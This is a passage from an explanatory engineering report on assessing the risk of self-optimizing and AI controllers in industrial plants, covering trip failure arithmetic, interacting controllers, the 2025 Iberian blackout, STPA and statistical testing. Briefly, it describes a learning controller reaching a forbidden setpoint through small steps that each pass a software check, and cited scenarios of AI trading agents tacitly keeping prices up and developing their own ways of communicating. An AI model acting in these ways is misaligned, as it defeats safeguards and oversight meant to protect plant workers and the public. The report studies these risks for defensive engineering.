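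Engineer Live reports that the controllers at the Fadhili gas plant can adapt to scenarios outside their training, and that engineers used the simulator to check how the controllers behaved near their limits. Those checks are useful evidence, but only about the disturbances the engineers simulated.

### More demands on the trip

Suppose that one or more of these mechanisms raises the frequency of overpressures tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 a year. The estimate is a product, so it also rises tenfold:

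1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵ deaths a year

The trip works as well as it did before, but an owner who tolerates at most 10⁻⁶ deaths a year now needs one with a PFD of 0.001.

The column also now faces one demand a year, the upper limit of the low-demand scale. The trip's PFD of 0.01 is correct only if the yearly test usually finds a hidden fault before the next demand occurs. If demands come every month, one will usually occur before the test finds the fault. The pressure will then rise until the relief valve opens, and technicians will discover the fault and repair it.

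Let λ be the number of hidden faults a year (0.02 for this trip), D the number of demands a year and T the time between tests in years. If demands arrive at random and technicians repair each fault as soon as they discover it, the number of failed demands a year is approximately:

λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) / (DT)]

The table compares this with the simple product of demands and PFD.

| Demands a year | Failed demands a year, simple product | Failed demands a year, formula | Faults that a test finds first |
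|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.00097 | 95% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0074 | 63% |
| 12 | 0.12 | 0.018 | 8% |

The two methods agree at 0.1 demands a year, but at 12 demands a year the simple product is more than six times too high because it counts the same fault again at every demand until the next test. Engineers therefore use the hourly scale for frequent demands, which is based on how often dangerous faults arise. This trip has 0.02 dangerous faults a year, or about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is in SIL 1.

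The simple product overestimates the risk here, but yearly testing has lost most of its value. The fault rate may also be out of date, because it describes a shut-off valve that rarely moves, and a valve that slams shut every month may wear out sooner.

### Sharing a sensor

In a 2026 trial at the Swedish research institute RISE, AI agents monitored a timber kiln in a simulated sawmill, diagnosed faults, and could request actions within preset limits. A moisture sensor gradually began to give false readings. None of the AI models identified the fault, according to the Swedish trade magazine Elektroniktidningen. The simulated timber was damaged, and no alarm went off.

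Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, says that an agent's tools limit both how well it can work and how dangerous it can be, because they determine what it can see and do. RISE is now working on giving agents more context for each measurement, such as the sensor's location, the unit and the reasonable range for the process. A temperature of 50 degrees, for example, is normal in a kiln but could mean a serious fault in a cooling system. The added context should help agents spot impossible readings, but a slowly drifting sensor can stay within the reasonable range for a long time. An agent would probably need a second source of information, such as the weight of the drying timber, to catch the drift.

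The magazine's article doesn't name the models, give the number of runs, or say whether a human operator or a conventional check for drift would have done better. The trial therefore shows that this kind of failure can happen, but not how often. The trial is part of a project called OTTO, which runs until April 2029. Vinnova's *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability* (2026), the funding agency's description of the project, includes plans for pilots in real industrial settings.

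A drifting sensor is more dangerous if the controller and a safety function both use it. The column's trip has its own pressure sensor, but suppose an engineer makes the learning controller use that sensor too because it is more accurate. If the sensor starts to read too low, the controller raises the real pressure to bring the reading back to the setpoint. The trip receives the same low reading and does nothing, so a single fault both causes the overpressure and disables the protection against it.

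If 5% of overpressures start this way, the trip fails on all of those and on 1% of the rest:

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595

The effective PFD is about 0.06, six times the original, which raises the estimate to about 6 × 10⁻⁶ deaths a year. The trip's rating doesn't change, because SIL 1 extends to a PFD of 0.1. Buying a better trip would hardly help. If its ordinary PFD were 0.001, the effective PFD would still be 0.051.

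Together, this sixfold increase and the earlier tenfold increase make the trip fail 15 times as often, not 60, because running the column closer to its limit doesn't make the sensor fail more often. The sensor still causes 0.005 overpressures a year (5% of 0.1), even if the total rises to 1. The trip then fails 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.01 ≈ 0.015 times a year, up from 0.001.

A controller can also get around a safeguard when the two share no hardware. Suppose a separate software check rejects any setpoint change of more than 2 kPa. A controller that learns from these rejections could still go from 170 to 185 kPa in eight smaller steps, and the check would allow each one, as designed. *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (Koelemij, 2026) describes a similar pattern in systems that an attacker has manipulated, where changes that look plausible individually add up to a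 loss of margin. An optimizer could make the same kind of changes without an attacker.

### Giving the controller no safety credit

The main engineering response is to give the learning controller no credit for reducing risk and to rely on conventional safety functions. Sinclair Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, argues that every operator, sensor and program can eventually be wrong, so a controller should never be its own last protection. In his view, an AI system may optimize, advise and coordinate, but it must not be able to change trip settings, suppress safety functions or bypass safeguards. The plants at Yokkaichi and Fadhili broadly follow this approach, since both kept their existing interlocks. The hand-back in the cooling trials would get no credit for reducing risk under this approach, because the controller's own predictions trigger it.

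With this approach, engineers don't have to predict everything the controller might do. But the column's estimate still depends on the assumption that the controller causes only 0.1 overpressures a year. Engineers who give the controller no credit at all must allow for any number of overpressures.

The column's owner can do this. However often the controller raises the pressure too far, each hidden fault in the trip can cause only one failed demand before technicians find and repair it. The trip therefore can't fail on demand more than 0.02 times a year, and the estimate for this sequence has an upper limit:

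0.02 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 2 × 10⁻⁵ deaths a year

That is 20 times what the owner tolerates. A trip with 0.001 dangerous faults a year would bring the limit down to 10⁻⁶. That fault rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, which is in SIL 2 on the hourly scale. If the owner pays for a trip one level better, they no longer need to know how often the controller makes this mistake.

The argument is strong for the column because the trip measures pressure directly and shutting off the steam makes the column safer. The argument also requires the trip to act faster than the pressure can rise, whatever the controller does. Where these conditions hold, a more detailed study of the controller seems unlikely to strengthen the claim about overpressure.

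Shared causes can undermine the limit, because it still treats the trip and the relief valve as independent. The controller may affect how often solvent deposits block both. Running the column at a higher pressure makes the solvent hotter, and hot amine breaks down faster, which can leave more deposits. The controller's effect can also be favourable, and Engineer Live reports less amine degradation at Fadhili.

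The limit allows for frequent demands, but it assumes that dangerous faults stay at 0.02 a year, and the wear those demands cause on the valve could raise that rate. People may also lose patience with a trip that stops production every month, and raise its setting or bypass it. Koelemij's rule stops the AI from changing the trip's settings, but the plant's managers still can.

A trip also protects only against the danger it measures. If the controller saved steam by leaving more hydrogen sulphide in the solvent, the treated gas could become toxic while the column's pressure stayed normal. Someone would have to foresee that hazard before the owner could add a separate safety function for it.

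The approach is weakest where stopping is dangerous. Shutting off the column's steam prevents the unit from cleaning the gas, but it also removes the source of the pressure. Other systems cannot be stopped as safely. Help Net Security points out that the KTH agent's resets can interrupt the industrial process it defends. When a generator disconnects to avoid damage, the other generators on the grid have to carry more load.

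Such systems need a fallback that keeps them running, usually a simpler controller. The fallback has to handle whatever state the learning controller leaves the plant in. If the column's old controller took over at 185 kPa, the pressure would vary as much as it did before, but around the new setpoint, and would be above the alarm limit 6.7% of the time. A safe handover would also have to lower the setpoint back to 170 kPa.

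## How does emergent behaviour arise, and can it be found in advance?

Suppose the owner of the invented gas column adds a second controller. The first adjusts the steam that heats the column, the new one adjusts the cooling at the top, and both try to hold the pressure at its setpoint. At each step, a controller measures the error, which is the gap between the pressure and the setpoint, and makes a correction 1.2 times as large. This factor is the controller's gain. A gain of 1 would remove the error exactly, so a gain of 1.2 overshoots a little. With one controller working alone, an error e becomes:

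e − 1.2e = −0.2e

The error changes sign and shrinks to a fifth of its size at every step. With both controllers on, each makes a full correction for the same error:

e − 1.2e − 1.2e = −1.4e

The error still changes sign, but now it grows by 40% at every step.

| Step | Error with one controller (kPa) | Error with both (kPa) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1.96 |
| 3 | −0.008 | −2.74 |
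| 4 | 0.0016 | 3.84 |
| 10 | 0.0000001 | 28.9 |

If the setpoint is 185 kPa, the tenth step takes the pressure well past the alarm limit of 200 kPa. Real valves can open and close only so far, so the swings would eventually stop growing, but the trip may have shut off the steam by then. Neither controller contains a fault, and each passes every test that engineers run on it separately.

For any number of controllers of this kind, the error shrinks only if their gains add up to less than 2. A joint test therefore goes out of date when the controllers learn. With gains of 0.9 each, two controllers multiply the error by −0.8 and pass. If both gains later rise to 1.2 through learning, the pressure diverges, although either controller alone would be stable at any gain below 2. A controller that tunes itself while the other is off for maintenance will settle on a gain of 1, which works best for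 a single controller. Two controllers with that gain multiply the error by −1, so the pressure swings back and forth indefinitely.

### Too many combinations to test

Testing machines together could reveal emergent behaviour in advance, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A fleet of 50 machines has 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs and 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 groups of three. At an hour per test, running day and night, testing every pair takes 51 days and testing every group of three takes more than two years. If each machine has three operating modes, each group of three has 27 combinations of modes, and testing every group in every combination takes about 60 years.

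Testing controllers only in pairs can miss instability that appears when more of them act together. Three controllers with gains of 0.8 are each stable alone, and any two of them together multiply the error by −0.6, which is also stable. All three together multiply it by −1.4, so the error grows.

Most machines in a fleet don't affect each other most of the time. They interact through something they share, such as a road, a steam pipe, a charging station or a radio channel. Analysts can therefore narrow the problem by first working out what the machines share, and the methods below are mainly systematic ways of doing that.

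### Unforeseen or irreducible

People use "emergent" for two kinds of behaviour. The first follows from the parts and their connections, but nobody worked it out beforehand. The two controllers are an example, since anyone who knew both gains and noticed that both controllers act on the same pressure could have predicted the divergence with a one-line calculation. The second supposedly would not follow even from complete knowledge of the parts and their connections. Philosophers call this strong emergence, and their usual candidate is consciousness.

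Engineers have finer classifications, such as Jochen Fromm's four types of emergence, which Kaloudi and Li use in *Comparison of risk analysis approaches for analyzing emergent misbehavior in autonomous systems*. In simple emergence, the parts affect one another without feedback from the whole. Weak emergence adds that feedback, multiple emergence has many feedback loops on different time scales, and strong emergence involves new properties at a higher level, such as between systems of systems. Kaloudi and Li limit their risk analysis to simple and weak emergence because these are predictable, at least in principle.

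If unforeseen behaviour follows from a system's parts and connections, an assessor can find the missing connection, add it to the model and calculate the effect. If some behaviour really did not follow from them, no analysis before operation could reveal it, and the assessor could only watch the finished system. Accident investigators have rarely needed to assume that such behaviour exists. Kaloudi and Li mention London's Millennium Footbridge, which closed after its designers failed to anticipate the sideways forces from people walking on it. Walkers adjust their steps to a swaying deck, which makes it sway more. Once engineers understood this, they could calculate the effect and fit dampers.

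A behaviour that can be derived in principle may still be impossible to derive in practice. The calculation for the two controllers requires both gains, and if the controllers keep learning, an assessor can only set limits on their future gains.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of Three Mile Island, that some systems will have accidents however well people run them, because they have complex interactions and are tightly coupled. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways that operators did not plan for and can't quickly see, so small faults can combine unexpectedly. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another with no time to stop and think and no spare stock or alternative route, so a failure spreads before anyone understands it. Extra safety devices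 only partly help because they add parts and connections of their own.

Perrow also thought that an organization could not both let people on the spot use their own judgement, which complex interactions require, and keep strict central control, which tight coupling requires.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, responded with studies of aircraft carriers, air traffic control and an electricity company, where they found complex, tightly coupled operations with remarkably few serious accidents. They credited constant training, overlapping checks and the reporting of small errors. They also found that authority could shift in a crisis from the highest-ranking person to whoever knew most about the problem, which directly answers Perrow's dilemma. Scott Sagan then compared both theories with the history of US nuclear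 weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a series of close calls behind an apparently excellent record, and concluded that Perrow's theory fitted better.

The dispute is hard to settle, partly because "inevitable" doesn't specify a rate. An accident with a probability of 10⁻⁶ a year is also inevitable if the plant runs for long enough. A short list of accidents can reflect either good organization or good luck. Neither theory gives an assessor a number, but both are relevant to self-optimizing systems. An optimizer that treats slack as waste removes it, which tightens the coupling. The practices that the Berkeley group admired depend on crews who know how their equipment behaves. Even the frozen model at Yokkaichi surprised its operators, and a controller that changes every night would give them less chance to learn how it behaves.

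### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply in the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage. The best account comes from a panel of 49 experts set up by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators. The panel published its final report on 20 March 2026, and ENTSO-E summarizes it in a set of briefing slides, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

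The explanation depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Bialek explains in *Iberian blackout* that equipment raises the voltage when it produces reactive power and lowers it when it absorbs reactive power. Transmission lines absorb reactive power on balance when heavily loaded and produce it when lightly loaded, so taking load off them raises the voltage.

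The trouble began with two oscillations, or rhythmic swings in power and voltage. The first lasted from 12:03 to 12:08 and swung 0.63 times a second. Investigators traced it to power converters, the electronics that connect solar and wind plants to the grid, and Bialek attributes it to faulty controls at one unnamed solar plant. The second, from 12:19 to 12:22, was a slower, well-known swing between the Iberian Peninsula and the far side of the European grid.

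Operators took standard measures, cutting exports to France and reconnecting transmission lines within Spain (ten by Bialek's count, 11 according to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026)). The oscillations died down, but the same power now flowed through more lines, each carrying less of it, so the voltage rose. Operators had also switched off some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations. Reconnecting them required a manual decision and took time. At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected.

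Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives most of the times in this table, and the slides give the rest.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise as large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on overvoltage, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
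| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, the last connection, disconnects |

Most Spanish renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of the voltage. When their output fell, they absorbed less, so the voltage rose. When overvoltage protection disconnected a plant to protect its equipment, the plant stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the plants that remained. Each disconnection also reduced the flow on the lines, which raised the voltage further.

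The grid's last defence made the high voltage worse. As generation disappeared, the frequency fell, and automatic schemes cut off customers to restore the balance, as designed. Cutting off customers also reduces the load on the lines, which raises the voltage. The schemes' designers had planned for a shortage of generation, but this one came when the voltage was already too high.

Spain lost 25,638 MW of load and Portugal 5,900 MW, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. Portugal's grid was fully restored at 00:22 the next morning, after nearly 12 hours, and Spain's transmission system at about 04:00, after about 15 and a half hours. ENTSO-E attributes the blackout to "a combination of many interacting factors", and its panel found no single root cause.

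This was only partly a case of sound parts interacting badly, because some equipment did not work as it should have. Several conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Some plants' overvoltage protection was set to act too early, and Digital Substation counts at least ten disconnections that broke the requirements. But the rules also left little safety margin. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, while some generators only had to stay connected up to 435 kV, so a plant could legally disconnect at a voltage the grid was allowed to reach.

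The panel considers that the operators' measures damped the oscillations. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American electricity research institute EPRI, argues that the measures did not fix the cause, since oscillations recurred throughout the morning. It also counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning and warns that rapid switching can outpace the software that checks whether the grid is secure. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review. Spain's regulator has since opened proceedings against both the grid operator and power companies, so the review's sponsors have an interest in who is blamed.

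The blackout came from relays with fixed thresholds, power plants with fixed ratios and people switching equipment by hand. No machine learning was involved, so the blackout is not evidence of how often learning controllers fail. It does show that one protective device can create the need for another to act, so it is wrong to multiply their probabilities as if they were independent.

Invented figures show how large the error from assuming independence can be. Suppose three power plants each trip on overvoltage on one day in a hundred. If the trips were independent, the probability of all three happening on the same day would be 0.01³ = 10⁻⁶. Now suppose that the first trip raises the voltage enough to trip a second plant half the time, and two trips then bring down the third nine times in ten. The probability that all three trip is then about 0.03 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.0135, which is 13,500 times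 as high.

Before the collapse, the grid had passed the industry's usual security check, which tests whether it could survive the loss of any one component. The check doesn't cover a gradual loss of margin followed by several linked trips. The panel's simulations afterwards showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, so the behaviour could be derived, at least with hindsight. Parts of the cascade remain unclear because many small solar installations disconnected without anyone measuring them.

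The panel recommends that renewable plants respond to voltage and that reactors switch automatically. Both changes would have helped in April 2025. But with them, many more controllers will be correcting the same voltage, so engineers will have to check the controllers' gains together.

### Learning agents on a grid

Researchers are still imagining what could go wrong when AI agents interact through infrastructure. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the Fraunhofer FOKUS institute in Berlin, examines a smart grid in which AI agents trade and manage electricity. It describes four patterns: trading agents that all move the same way and make the market volatile, agents that keep prices up without explicit agreement, markets that become chaotic because they mix different kinds of agents, and agents that develop their own ways of communicating.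 Because these are scenarios built from existing research, they suggest what to look for but not how often it would happen.

Trading agents that move together are the easiest to connect with physical harm. Suppose software controls 50 batteries, each of which can raise or lower its output by 10 MW in response to prices. If the batteries chose independently and at random, their changes would mostly cancel, with a typical total of about 71 MW (10 × √50). If all 50 responded to the same price in the same way, the total would be 500 MW, about as much as the drop in renewable output at the start of the voltage rise in Spain. Market rules already synchronize power plants to some extent, and EPRI notes that schedule changes at the top of the hour have contributed to oscillations. Learning agents could also move together at times that aren't in any schedule.

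### Guide words for a quarry

Engineers have tried to extend familiar methods to systems of systems. One test case is an electric quarry developed by Volvo Construction Equipment, where driverless battery-powered haulers carry rock between loaders and crushers. The University of York's *SUCCESS* (2020), the report of a project on the quarry's safety, explains why analysing each machine on its own is not enough. Existing standards are mostly written for machines with a driver who can press the emergency button. They also don't cover hazards that depend on the whole site, such as haulers that are still running when a rescue team comes to help an injured worker.

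In *System of Systems Hazard Analysis Using HAZOP and FTA*, Ul Muram, Javed and Punnekkat apply HAZOP to the messages between machines as well as to the machines. The team asks what happens if a message arrives late, goes to the wrong machine or contains too little information, rather than asking about "more pressure" in a pipe.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Late | A wheel loader's position reaches a hauler late | The hauler comes too close to another machine |
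| Less | A hauler receives only part of its instructions | It enters a restricted area |
| Incorrect | A hauler receives the wrong route | It drives into an area where people are working |
| Other than | Instructions go to a different hauler | That hauler injures someone or damages a machine |

The team then uses fault trees to trace such events back to their causes, which can lie in a different machine from the one that does the harm. This extension is practical because it needs few new concepts and many engineers already know both methods. But it would easily miss the problem with the column's two controllers, which are connected only through the pressure and send each other no messages that could be late or wrong.

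### Systems-theoretic process analysis

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from a system's control loops. It treats safety as a control problem and component failure as just one way to lose control. Leveson (2026), the MIT engineer who developed STPA, argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that accidents increasingly come from parts that work as designed but interact unsafely.

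Leveson's main example is an explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands in 2014, during a restart after maintenance. Operators were warming a reactor with ethylbenzene, which unexpectedly reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. The liquid in a separation vessel then rose too high, and an automatic system closed the line to the flare to keep liquid out, which also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could handle, and the reactor exploded. Leveson points out that the protective devices all did what their designers intended. The plant's designers had relied on old tests showing that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests.

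STPA has four steps, which work as follows for the column's two controllers.

1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. Here the loss is death or injury from escaping gas, and the hazardous state is a pressure above the column's limit.
2. They draw the control structure, with an arrow for each command and each piece of feedback. The drawing shows two controllers that act on one pressure and read the same measurement, with no arrow between them.
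3. They go through each control action and ask when it would be unsafe, using four fixed categories.
4. They look for scenarios that could explain each unsafe action, including wrong beliefs about the process, missing feedback and management decisions.

The third step might give these results for the controller that adjusts the cooling.

| Category | Unsafe action |
|---|---|
| Not provided | It doesn't increase the cooling when the pressure is high and the steam controller is off |
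| Provided | It makes a full correction while the steam controller is correcting the same error |
| Too early, too late or out of order | It responds to a measurement from before the steam controller's last correction |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | It keeps cooling after the steam controller has brought the pressure down |

In the fourth step, the analysts ask why the controller would make a full correction at the wrong time. STPA assumes that every controller has a process model, a representation of what it controls. The cooling controller's model doesn't include the steam controller, so it treats the steam controller's corrections as outside disturbances. Engineers may have tuned each controller with the other switched off, or each may have since learned a higher gain. The analysts can then write a requirement, for example that only one controller may correct the pressure at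 a time, or that fixed logic outside both controllers must cap each gain at 0.8. With that cap, the two controllers together multiply the error by −0.6 at worst.

STPA shows that this pair needs checking, but engineers still have to calculate the factor of −1.4 or find it by simulation. If the analysts leave the second controller out of the drawing, the analysis will miss the interaction, just as the system's designers did.

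Drawing the whole control structure is harder when different companies own the parts. In *Towards a Risk Analysis Method for Systems-of-Systems Based on Systems Thinking*, Axelsson and Kobetski adapt the approach by adding the owners to the structure, above the machines and the software that coordinates them. Their method ends with requirements for each company's system, which should assume as little as possible about how that system works inside. For example, a company can promise to respect a cap on gain without revealing its algorithm. They also expect analysts to repeat parts of the work as the systems evolve, which would be a lot of work if several systems change every night.

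### What the methods found and missed

The STPA handbook states that STPA has found everything the older methods found, and more, in every comparison. Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System*, note that the handbook gives no direct references for this claim. They ran their own comparison on a planned fleet of driverless container carriers that would share roads with trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. Three researchers used STPA and two used HAZOP, for about the same amount of time.

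The two teams found mostly similar scenarios, particularly where commands came late or in the wrong order. STPA was better suited to finding cases where the system does what its designers intended and still causes harm, because HAZOP looks for deviations from that intention. STPA also prompted the team to consider the surrounding conditions and whether a command had been carried out. But it required much more training, and its long written results made the most important points hard to see quickly. These are the participants' own judgements of one case, without a count of what each team found. The teams also exchanged some ideas at the start.

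Leveson considers a study at a fertilizer plant the most scientific comparison of STPA with HAZOP. It examined a unit that removes carbon dioxide from gas and closely resembles the invented column. The HAZOP team had decades of experience and recommended 436 actions, but it missed a problem with the seal gas supply during a shutdown of another unit. That problem later contributed to a hydrogen fire. Neither team knew about the fire when it did its analysis. The case is good evidence that a careful HAZOP can miss a serious interaction, but one plant can't show how often that happens.

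In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), 21 students analysed safety-critical software with STPA, fault trees and FMEA. STPA scored 12% higher for effectiveness than FMEA and 21% higher than fault trees, but it took an average of 22 minutes longer than FMEA and 28 minutes longer than fault trees. Experienced engineers working on a real plant might well get different results.

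Google has also tried STPA on the reliability of its services. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and Google judged that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for a small effort, although important defects are easier to recognize after an incident.

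Kaloudi and Li compared four methods on a hypothetical swarm of drones that receives false sensor data. A version of STPA that also covers security handled interactions and feedback well but could not express uncertainty. Bayesian networks, which calculate how evidence about one event changes the probability of others, handled uncertainty well but could not discover which parts depend on each other. This suggests using STPA to find the connections and a quantitative method to estimate their effects.

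### Hazards without probabilities

Fault trees rely on failure records from many similar parts, but the scenarios from STPA are often design flaws, such as engineers tuning each controller with the other switched off. A flaw like this is either present or absent, and there is no large set of similar cases to count.

Leveson doesn't regard this as a defect. She defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints, whereas this report defines it by probability and severity combined. She thinks most software-related losses come from mistaken requirements, so a failure rate for software measures the wrong thing. She also argues that engineers who assess a finished design face pressure to show that it is safe, because changing it would cost too much. She recommends that they use STPA early, remove the hazards it reveals, and monitor the design's assumptions during operation,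 such as the assumed composition of the catalyst at Moerdijk. For the two controllers, that would mean monitoring the sum of their gains.

That argument is strong when removing a hazard is cheap, but weaker when an owner has hundreds of possible improvements and can't afford them all. Heikkilä and colleagues observe that neither STPA nor HAZOP provides a way to decide which hazards to deal with first, and conclude that both need a quantitative method alongside them.

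Sometimes the missing number is how often a situation occurs, which people can count. With gains of 1.2, the pressure always diverges when both controllers are on, so the estimate depends on how often both are on. Suppose operators leave both on by mistake twice a year, and the pressure reaches the trip's limit each time. The column then has 2.1 demands on the trip a year instead of 0.1. By the formula for frequent demands, the estimate rises from 10⁻⁶ to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ deaths a year.

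An interlock that lets only one controller run at a time would remove most of that increase. If it failed one time in a hundred, it would leave 0.02 extra demands a year, and the estimate would be about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. The owner would need evidence that the interlock fails that rarely.

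## How much testing would show that a failure is rare enough?

The interlock that keeps the gas column's two controllers from running together has to work at least 99 times in 100. Engineers could test this by repeatedly trying to start the second controller while the first is running. If the interlock's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.01, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. A higher PFD makes 299 straight passes even less likely, so 299 passes without a failure give 95% confidence that the PFD is below 0.01.

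### The zero-failure bound

The same reasoning applies to equipment that runs continuously. If dangerous failures arrive at a constant rate of λ an hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The 95% bound is the rate at which this probability equals 0.05:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / T ≈ 3/T

After T failure-free hours, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/T. After n failure-free demands, the 95% upper bound on the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is about 3/n. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, which is ln 100.

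Showing a PFD of 10⁻³ therefore takes about 3,000 failure-free demands. Showing a rate of 10⁻⁷ failures an hour takes 3 × 10⁷ failure-free hours, which is about 3,400 years on one machine or 34 years on a hundred identical ones. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) matches such figures to the safety integrity levels (SILs) of IEC 61508, using the least strict value in each band.

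| SIL | PFD below | Failure-free demands (95% / 99%) | Failures per hour below | Failure-free hours (95% / 99%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻¹ | 30 / 46 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 / 460,000 |
| 2 | 10⁻² | 300 / 460 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million / 4.6 million |
| 3 | 10⁻³ | 3,000 / 4,600 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million / 46 million |
| 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 / 46,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million / 460 million |

Ladkin notes that IEC 61508 has no explicit numerical targets of this sort for software alone. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the standard highly recommends statistical testing for validating SIL 4 software, but another part states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

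A system that only just meets its target will probably fail the test. With a PFD of exactly 10⁻³, it has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 demands without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it needs a PFD about 28 times lower than the target. If one failure occurs and the testers continue without changing the software, the number of demands required rises from about 3,000 to about 4,700.

Nobody could directly test the estimate of 10⁻⁶ deaths a year for the column, since that would take 3 million column-years without a death from this cause. The separate parts of the estimate are easier to test. Showing that the controller causes fewer than 0.1 overpressures a year would take 30 column-years without one, or a single year on 30 identical columns that all run the same frozen model. Multiplying the tested parts together again relies on the assumption that they fail independently.

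### Reliability beyond the reach of testing

Some systems need failure rates far lower than those in the table. Civil aviation rules call for fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per flight hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Showing the required rate by the zero-failure bound takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

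Littlewood and Strigini also asked what someone with no initial opinion about the software could learn from a test. Under one way of representing such ignorance, a program that has run for t hours without failure has a 50% chance of running for another t hours. To have even odds on a million hours after testing for only a thousand, someone must have been nearly that confident before the test. In one of their examples, the person had already put the probability that the program would last a million hours at 46%.

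They then went through the other kinds of evidence that might fill the gap:

- **Debugging records.** Testers find the frequent faults early, so each later repair improves the program less. In one command and control system, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130.
- **A good development method.** If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable product in all of n projects, someone who began with no opinion should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%, which is a long way from near-certainty.
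- **Mathematical proof.** A proof applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong.

Combining these kinds of evidence supports stronger claims, but Littlewood and Strigini concluded that the improvement fell well short of what the most critical systems required.

NASA engineers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before failing. On average, testers would wait over a million years for the first failure with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units running at once.

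Redundancy could make failures much rarer if the redundant programs failed independently, but independence is hard to show. Suppose three teams each write a version of the program, and the computer takes a majority vote. If each version fails on one execution in a million, and the versions fail independently, two or more will fail together on only about three executions in a trillion. Now suppose each version fails 10⁻⁴ times an hour and two fail together 10⁻⁵ times an hour. A year of testing will probably show no joint failures. Testers who took this as evidence of independence would claim a joint failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ an hour, over 300 times too low. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found many more joint failures than independence would predict.

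Systems that rarely receive inputs are an exception to this argument. Flight control software processes about ten inputs a second, so it has to be almost perfect on each one, while a system that receives one input a month has far fewer chances to fail. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing such a system to the same target would take only 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. They set such systems aside because they aren't usually real-time, and they warn that slower systems usually take longer to test. But the column's pressure trip is close to this case. It receives between one demand in ten years and one a month, and a simulated demand on its logic might take a minute, so 3,000 of them would take 50 hours. These tests would leave out the shut-off valve, and they would be only as good as the simulated pressures.

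Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found their basic message still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but the doubt was now about whether the test equipment worked properly and whether the software that marked each response as right or wrong could be trusted. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England had needed a PFD of 10⁻⁷, and a proposed newer design needed 10⁻⁹.

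They also corrected readers who credited them with a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ on how rare anyone can show software failures to be. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing. They said that if they rewrote the paper, they would put more emphasis on how much confidence a claim deserves.

### Starting from what the assessor can defend

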